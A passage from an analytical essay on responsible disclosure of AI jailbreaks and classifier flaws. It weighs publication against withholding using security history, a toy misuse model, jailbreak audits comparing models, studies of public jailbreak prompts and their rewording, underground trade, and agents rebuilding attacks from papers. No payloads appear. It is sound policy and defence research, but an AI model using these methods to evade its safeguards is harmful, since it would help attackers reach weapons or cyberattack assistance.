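The fear was understandable after June. Amazon had not posted its finding publicly, yet within about a day of Jassy's call every user had lost both models. A researcher who values access to powerful models might well conclude that demonstrating a serious flaw would harm the public more than leaving it alone. Officials who want researchers to come forward therefore have reason to explain in advance what evidence would justify a ban, and to give the developer time to fix the flaw before imposing one.

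Outsiders can't rate a jailbreak's severity from an announcement alone. Anthropic had written on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and without a demonstration, outsiders couldn't tell whether that had changed. Pliny could have asked a reviewer to test the jailbreak and publish the number of forbidden requests it unlocked, which would have given the claim some support without releasing the prompt. That might still have led to the ban he feared, since the government had acted in June on a report the public never saw.

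Withholding a jailbreak from the public is also different from withholding it from the developer. The draft scale gives a discoverability score of zero to a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, which assumes that the jailbreak has been reported to someone. If a researcher tells nobody, the developer can't train a classifier against the jailbreak, and it will keep working for anyone else who finds it.

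## Whether withholding reduces harm

Withholding a payload prevents harm only if someone would have copied it from the publication and misused it, and could not have found an equally effective one elsewhere. People who design ciphers, locks and, later, software have argued since the nineteenth century about how often that happens. Much, but not all, of what they learned applies to classifiers.

### The case for openness

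In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, provided that the key stays secret. Engineers now apply this principle to security in general, and they criticize systems that are safe only while nobody understands them as "security through obscurity". A content filter that works only until people learn its blind spots is such a system. But Kerckhoffs's principle is advice to designers, and it doesn't settle what researchers should publish. Someone whose cipher key leaks can choose another within minutes, whereas a classifier has no key to change, so its maker has to retrain it to fix a blind spot.

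The full-disclosure movement held that anyone who finds a flaw should publish all the details at once. Messages to its mailing list, such as Walton's *Before We Knew It*, ended with the motto "We believe in it". Supporters argue that attackers may already know about the flaw, that users can't protect themselves from flaws they don't know about, and that publicity forces vendors to act. SecurityWeek describes quick sharing as the ethos of the whole industry, but warns that attackers often move faster than vendors.

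AI companies also leave some reported flaws open. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times article republished in The Spokesman-Review, reports that the security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a way past Claude's safeguards against hacking, and that the method still worked weeks later. Publicity might have led Anthropic to fix the flaw sooner, but the fix might have been a bad one, because closing the loophole could stop companies from using Claude to test their own defences.

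### The case for restraint

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the vocabulary for the opposing view in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or helps someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguished several kinds. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or, in classifier research, an attack payload. A general idea, such as a new category of failure, can be hazardous without any details. Drawing attention to something already public can also be hazardous, and a headline about a jailbreak "too dangerous to release" creates this kind of attention hazard. Withholding only the payload addresses only the data hazard.

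AI researchers had their first big public argument about such hazards in February 2019. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back its larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how critics responded with arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. A team at the University of Washington built a fake news generator called Grover and released the code so that others could study defences.

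Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected to OpenAI's delay because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he accepted that they carried dangers but said this made openness more important. The students' argument also has a gap, because they proved only that two capable students could rebuild the model, and publishing it gave it to people who couldn't have rebuilt it themselves.

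GPT-2 is an imperfect precedent for a classifier flaw. OpenAI withheld a whole tool, and no company could have issued a fix that stopped it from writing fake reviews. A jailbreak, by contrast, stops working once the developer trains a classifier to catch it.

### When publishing helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should ask why conclusions about disclosure hold for software instead of simply borrowing them. They list conditions that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. The table applies the main conditions to classifiers.

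| Condition | Publishing is safer if | Classifier flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' existing knowledge | They have the finding or would soon get it | Likely for a weak filter that anyone can test, unlikely for a jailbreak that took experts weeks |
| Attackers' ability to use it | They would need further skill or resources | A payload needs only copying, while a broad description takes work |
| Defenders' existing knowledge | They would not have found the flaw themselves | Varies, since developers see far more traffic but outsiders still find failures they missed |
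| People available to work on a repair | Publication brings in more of them | Few for a closed product, because only its maker can retrain it |
| A working repair | One exists | Usually a partial one, which may block more harmless content |
| Spreading the repair | It reaches everyone cheaply | Immediate on the maker's servers, slow for downloaded filters |

Software flaws meet most of these conditions, lock flaws meet few of them, and classifier flaws fall in between. Software flaws are fairly easy to find, a patch often takes a few weeks and removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and owners could fully protect themselves only by giving up master keys.

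A publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone." Beginners can't use an abstract description, and experts may not need one. Who falls in the zone depends on what is published. A finished payload helps people with almost no skill, while a new method mainly helps people who can already write jailbreaks but hadn't thought of that one. Withholding the payload therefore protects against the larger and less skilled group.

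Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. The Grover team found that when they used a detector to discard the fake articles it recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect. If Fencepost's maker let everyone download the repaired filter, evaders could similarly test posts against it in private until one passed.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common justification that researchers may as well publish a finding because someone else soon will. If every team reasons this way, every finding gets published. They advise researchers to choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow. This doesn't apply to attackers who discover a finding themselves, since they won't follow the field's rules.

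"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively concludes that publication will more often do net harm in AI than in computer security, mainly because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. That reason doesn't apply to classifier flaws, because a company can change its classifier. For classifiers, whether withholding reduces harm depends more on how rare the finding is and how quickly the company acts.

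### A model of the extra misuse

A small model with invented numbers shows how those two factors interact. Imagine that 100 members of the chess forum want to post about gardening, and that each would do so once a day if they knew how to get past Fencepost. Ten already know. Each of the other 90 would find out alone after τ days on average, with the same chance of success every day. If the researchers publish the payload, all of them have it at once. If the flaw stays open for T days in either case, publication adds

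extra posts = 90 × τ × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

If a flaw stays open for 30 days, publishing the payload adds about 2,570 posts when members would have needed 300 days on average to find it themselves, 855 when they would have needed ten days, and 90 when they would have needed one. Publication cannot reduce misuse unless it leads to an earlier repair.

Now let the maker repair the filter after P days if the researchers publish and after W days if they report the flaw privately. The total number of gardening posts is

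published: 100 × P

withheld: 100 × W − 90 × τ × (1 − e^(−W/τ))

| Situation | Average search (τ) | Repair if published (P) | Repair if withheld (W) | Posts if published | Posts if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to find, responsive maker | 300 days | Day 20 | Day 30 | 2,000 | 431 |
| Easy to find, responsive maker | 10 days | Day 20 | Day 30 | 2,000 | 2,145 |
| Hard to find, maker ignores private reports | 300 days | Day 20 | Day 365 | 2,000 | 17,500 |
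| Hard to find, slow repair either way | 300 days | Day 365 | Day 365 | 36,500 | 17,500 |

Withholding is much better when the flaw is hard to find and the maker responds to a private report. In that case, publishing would be better only if it led to a repair within about four days. Publishing is slightly better when members can find the payload quickly, and much better when the maker ignores private reports. If publicity can't speed up the repair, withholding is better again.

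The usual compromise, publishing the failure rate and a general description, can do less harm than either alternative. Suppose the publicity brings the repair forward from day 30 to day 20. If the description doesn't help evaders, the total for the hard-to-find flaw falls from 431 posts to about 260. If it cuts their average search from 300 days to ten, the total rises to about 1,220. The break-even point is a search of about 71 days, so a description can make the payload four times easier to find and still do less harm than silence, as long as it hastens the repair.

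In the model, every would-be evader reads the paper, which exaggerates the harm of publishing, and the harm stops when the maker repairs the filter. The second assumption is roughly true of forum posts but not of instructions, which people can still use after the repair. If the payload makes the chess chatbot explain how to prune roses, the harm depends on how many people ever obtain the explanation. If the payload is published, all 100 could have the explanation on the first day, even if the maker repairs the filter on the second. If the payload is reported privately, about 19 would have the explanation if the repair takes 30 days, and 73 if it takes a year. For lasting instructions, publication reduces harm only if the repair arrives before most of the people who would misuse the payload have seen it.

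### What happened with software flaws

Bilge and Dumitras, in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, used data that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from computers around the world to find malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they exploited became public. According to the summary Walton posted, they identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 not previously known to have been used that early. A typical attack lasted 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000-fold. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Attacks Thrive for Months Before Disclosure* adds that most of the rise came within 30 days.

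Both sides can cite these results. Secrecy did not protect the first victims, who were under attack for most of a year, but it kept the number of attacks small. The 100,000-fold increase is the largest in the study, and it does not isolate the effect of publishing the details, because Bilge and Dumitras had no comparable group of flaws that stayed secret.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) makes a fairer comparison, between attacks on flaws that went through full disclosure and attacks on flaws that went through limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, but the attacks also ended sooner, according to *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2016). The chess forum model has the same pattern, with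 more misuse at first and an earlier end. However, researchers didn't choose between full and limited disclosure at random, so the two groups of flaws may have differed.

An older analysis, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure*, reports that patched flaws drew more attacks, on average, than either secret flaws or published but unpatched ones. A patch can also attract attackers because it reveals what was wrong, and many users are slow to install it. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long fixes for flaws in Linux took to reach Android, which is built on it. After the original fix became public, it took a median of 21.5 days to reach the monthly versions of Android's core software and 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones, though the Pixel figure is based on only eight cases.

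When a filter runs on its maker's servers, outsiders can't compare its old and new versions, and users have no patch to install. Publishing after a repair is therefore safer for such a filter than the software studies would suggest, unless the payload also works on another company's filter.

Attackers also ignore most of what researchers publish. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) cites estimates that attackers exploit only about 15% of disclosed flaws and may use the same exploit for two or three years before replacing it on a large scale. In one sample of about 20 zero-day flaws (flaws attacked before a patch existed), two accounted for millions of attacks and most for a few dozen each. An attacker whose current method works has little reason to read a new paper, but attackers are more likely to use a complete, working tool. After someone released the source code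 of Mirai, a program that had hijacked internet-connected devices in 2016, copycat versions appeared, according to SecurityWeek.

Software flaws can stay secret for a long time. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* studied flaws that had no public fix. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that the data came from a single anonymous research group and covered 2002 to 2016. It also reports that the public still didn't know about more than half of the flaws. If two groups rarely find the same flaw, keeping one secret does keep it from others.

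### How easily others find a jailbreak

For some chatbots, the opposite seems to be true of jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit by FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs. The team collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and had a program combine them at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks. An experienced tester then assembled another 500 by hand. The team tested each candidate on increasingly large sets of harmful requests in five areas: biology, chemistry, explosives, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area.

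| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random candidates | In 500 expert candidates | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a beginner would spend. The counts of successful answers may be too low. In a check against human readers, the automatic judges missed about 24% of successful answers and counted about 2% of failures as successes. They didn't test whether the instructions were correct.

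Random search and the expert also found the same weak points. Their success rates across the ten combinations of two vulnerable models and five subjects had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. The two approaches weren't fully independent, because both used the same collection of techniques. But those techniques are mostly public, so other people could start with much the same collection.

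Withholding one jailbreak for Grok 4.5 therefore protects very little, since an attacker with the right tools could find another for the price of a restaurant meal. Withholding one for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol protects much more, because working jailbreaks are rarer when safeguards are better, and publishing one can do more harm. Neither model is immune, however. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a recent universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

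FAR.AI followed the usual compromise of naming the models, publishing the counts and the general kinds of technique, and redacting operational details. It sent the full report to AI companies before publication and offers it on request to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. The audit provides an argument for naming the weakest models despite the risk, which is that dangerous users can already compare models to find a weak one, while customers and regulators can't easily run 1,500 jailbreaks themselves.

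### Hoarding, trade and the life of a public jailbreak

Some people hoard new jailbreaks so that they can go on using them without AI companies closing the loophole, according to the New York Times article. Others sell them. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* summarises a study by Open Measures, a firm that monitors fringe websites. The study describes a division of labour in which people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. The article gives no prices or volumes and sometimes blurs the sale of jailbreaks with the sale of stolen data, so it shows that a trade exists but not how large it is.

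Attackers hoard and trade jailbreaks, which weakens the case for withholding because some of them already have what the researcher is hiding. But these practices also suggest that secrecy has value, since nobody would hoard or buy a jailbreak that was freely available and kept working just as long after publication. If the researcher reports the jailbreak privately to the developer, the developer can fix the flaw, which also stops the hoarders' copies from working.

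Jailbreaks used to keep working long after they became public. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Five succeeded about 95% of the time on two of OpenAI's models, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time, but slightly rewording the most effective ones restored much of their success. Public availability did not produce a quick fix, which counts against the claim that exposure forces vendors to act. OpenAI had less experience and weaker filters then, so the same delay would be more surprising now.

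Public jailbreaks give defenders something to learn from. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues assembled a dated set of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first but 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained a detector every week on its own verdicts, it missed only 0.3% over the whole period while flagging 0.1% of harmless requests. This worked because public jailbreaks changed slowly. They assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and weren't trying to evade it, so the result may not hold against people who keep their jailbreaks private. The detector also couldn't learn from jailbreaks that weren't in its data, and they had to build a separate system to look for entirely new kinds.

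### Rebuilding an attack from its paper

Authors who withhold their code assume that readers can't easily recreate it from the text. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this assumption in *Jailbreak Foundry*. They built a system of AI agents that reads a jailbreak paper, writes a program to carry out the attack, and checks the program against the paper. It rebuilt 30 published attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were, on average, 5.7 percentage points above or below the published ones.

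The system could also consult the original code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the paper for the other eight. Those eight attacks' reported success rates averaged 90.0%, and the rebuilt versions averaged 85.6%. In a separate comparison of five attacks, the system averaged 66.5% from the text alone and 86.3% with the code. The code raised success rates by about five percentage points for simple attacks and by 49 for the attack that gained most.

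Withholding the code therefore does little to stop people from rebuilding a simple attack, though it does more against a complicated one. The test doesn't cover the usual compromise of describing an attack only in general terms, because these papers printed their prompt templates and the agents copied them word for word. Nobody appears to have measured how often an attack can be rebuilt from a general description. The closest evidence is the second poetry study, which reached nearly the same success rate with new poems. This suggests that a description can be enough when the idea is simple.

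Before publishing, a researcher could ask a colleague, or an AI model in a secure setting, to reconstruct the attack from the redacted draft. If either succeeds within half an hour, withholding the payload has achieved little, and the method also needs to be withheld until the developer has fixed the flaw.

### Whether the papers are worth writing

The more researchers would learn from a payload, the more withholding it hinders science. Rando (2025), in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, argues that most new jailbreak papers teach little. He compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for slightly higher scores. A typical paper takes a known weakness, varies the attack and reports that it works 5% more often. Researchers still test new defences with one of the early automated attacks rather than its slightly improved successors, which suggests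 that the improvements weren't very useful.

Rando thinks researchers should ask whether they are about to find a new vulnerability or only a better way to exploit an old one. He recommends working on new kinds of system or on defences that their makers claim are robust. He thinks showing that a small change to a blocked attack makes it work again adds little, because everyone knows that blocking a particular attack does not fix the underlying weakness.

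The version on ICLR Blogposts includes replies from colleagues. Some said that authors are poor judges of their own impact, so reviewers should share the responsibility. Rando agrees but thinks that self-reflection still helps. Others said that even minor papers train people and build a community that may later make a breakthrough. He largely accepts this but would rather those people worked on more promising problems. A third reply was that systems are becoming more robust in practice. Rando attributes most of that progress to closed products with many hidden components, which protect users but make it harder to tell whether anyone understands the problem better. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress has been slow even on simple "toy" problems, and that weak evaluations have often held it back.

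A paper can also be worth publishing for reasons other than novelty. FAR.AI's audit uses mostly known techniques, but customers can learn from it that two leading products fail where two others don't. Readers of such a paper lose little if it omits the prompts. Rando wants more papers that reveal new weaknesses in robust systems, and his test is a good guide to which papers to write. But those papers could also help attackers most, so they need the most care before publication.

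### Low-stakes and high-stakes content

In most platform filter failures, a payload does limited damage. Anyone can write a rude post that a filter misses, a moderator can delete it, and the author gains no lasting ability to cause harm. Attackers can usually find such posts quickly by trial and error, and vendors may take years to repair the weakness. In the model, these conditions favour publication. Once the vendor has had a fair chance to respond, researchers can usually publish their examples with masking and warnings. An exception is a payload that would let a crowd send the same abuse to one person or a small group, since deleting each message doesn't undo the harm.

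Weapons are at the other extreme, because one capable user may be enough to cause a disaster. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak chatbots for help with weapons and attacks. In such cases, researchers should withhold the prompt until every affected developer has blocked it, and never publish the harmful answers. The strongest objection is that a determined person can use an openly released model and remove its safeguards, which, according to the New York Times article, now takes very little effort. This objection holds only if the open model can give equally good help. If the guarded model is far more capable, publishing the prompt would still give an attacker help that no open model can.

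Help with cyberattacks falls between the two, because it loses its value as users install patches, though the Pixel figures show that this can take months. A researcher who has jailbroken a chatbot into finding a real software flaw can publish the prompt once the chatbot's filters block it, but should withhold details of the flaw until the software's maker has released a patch and most users have had time to install it.
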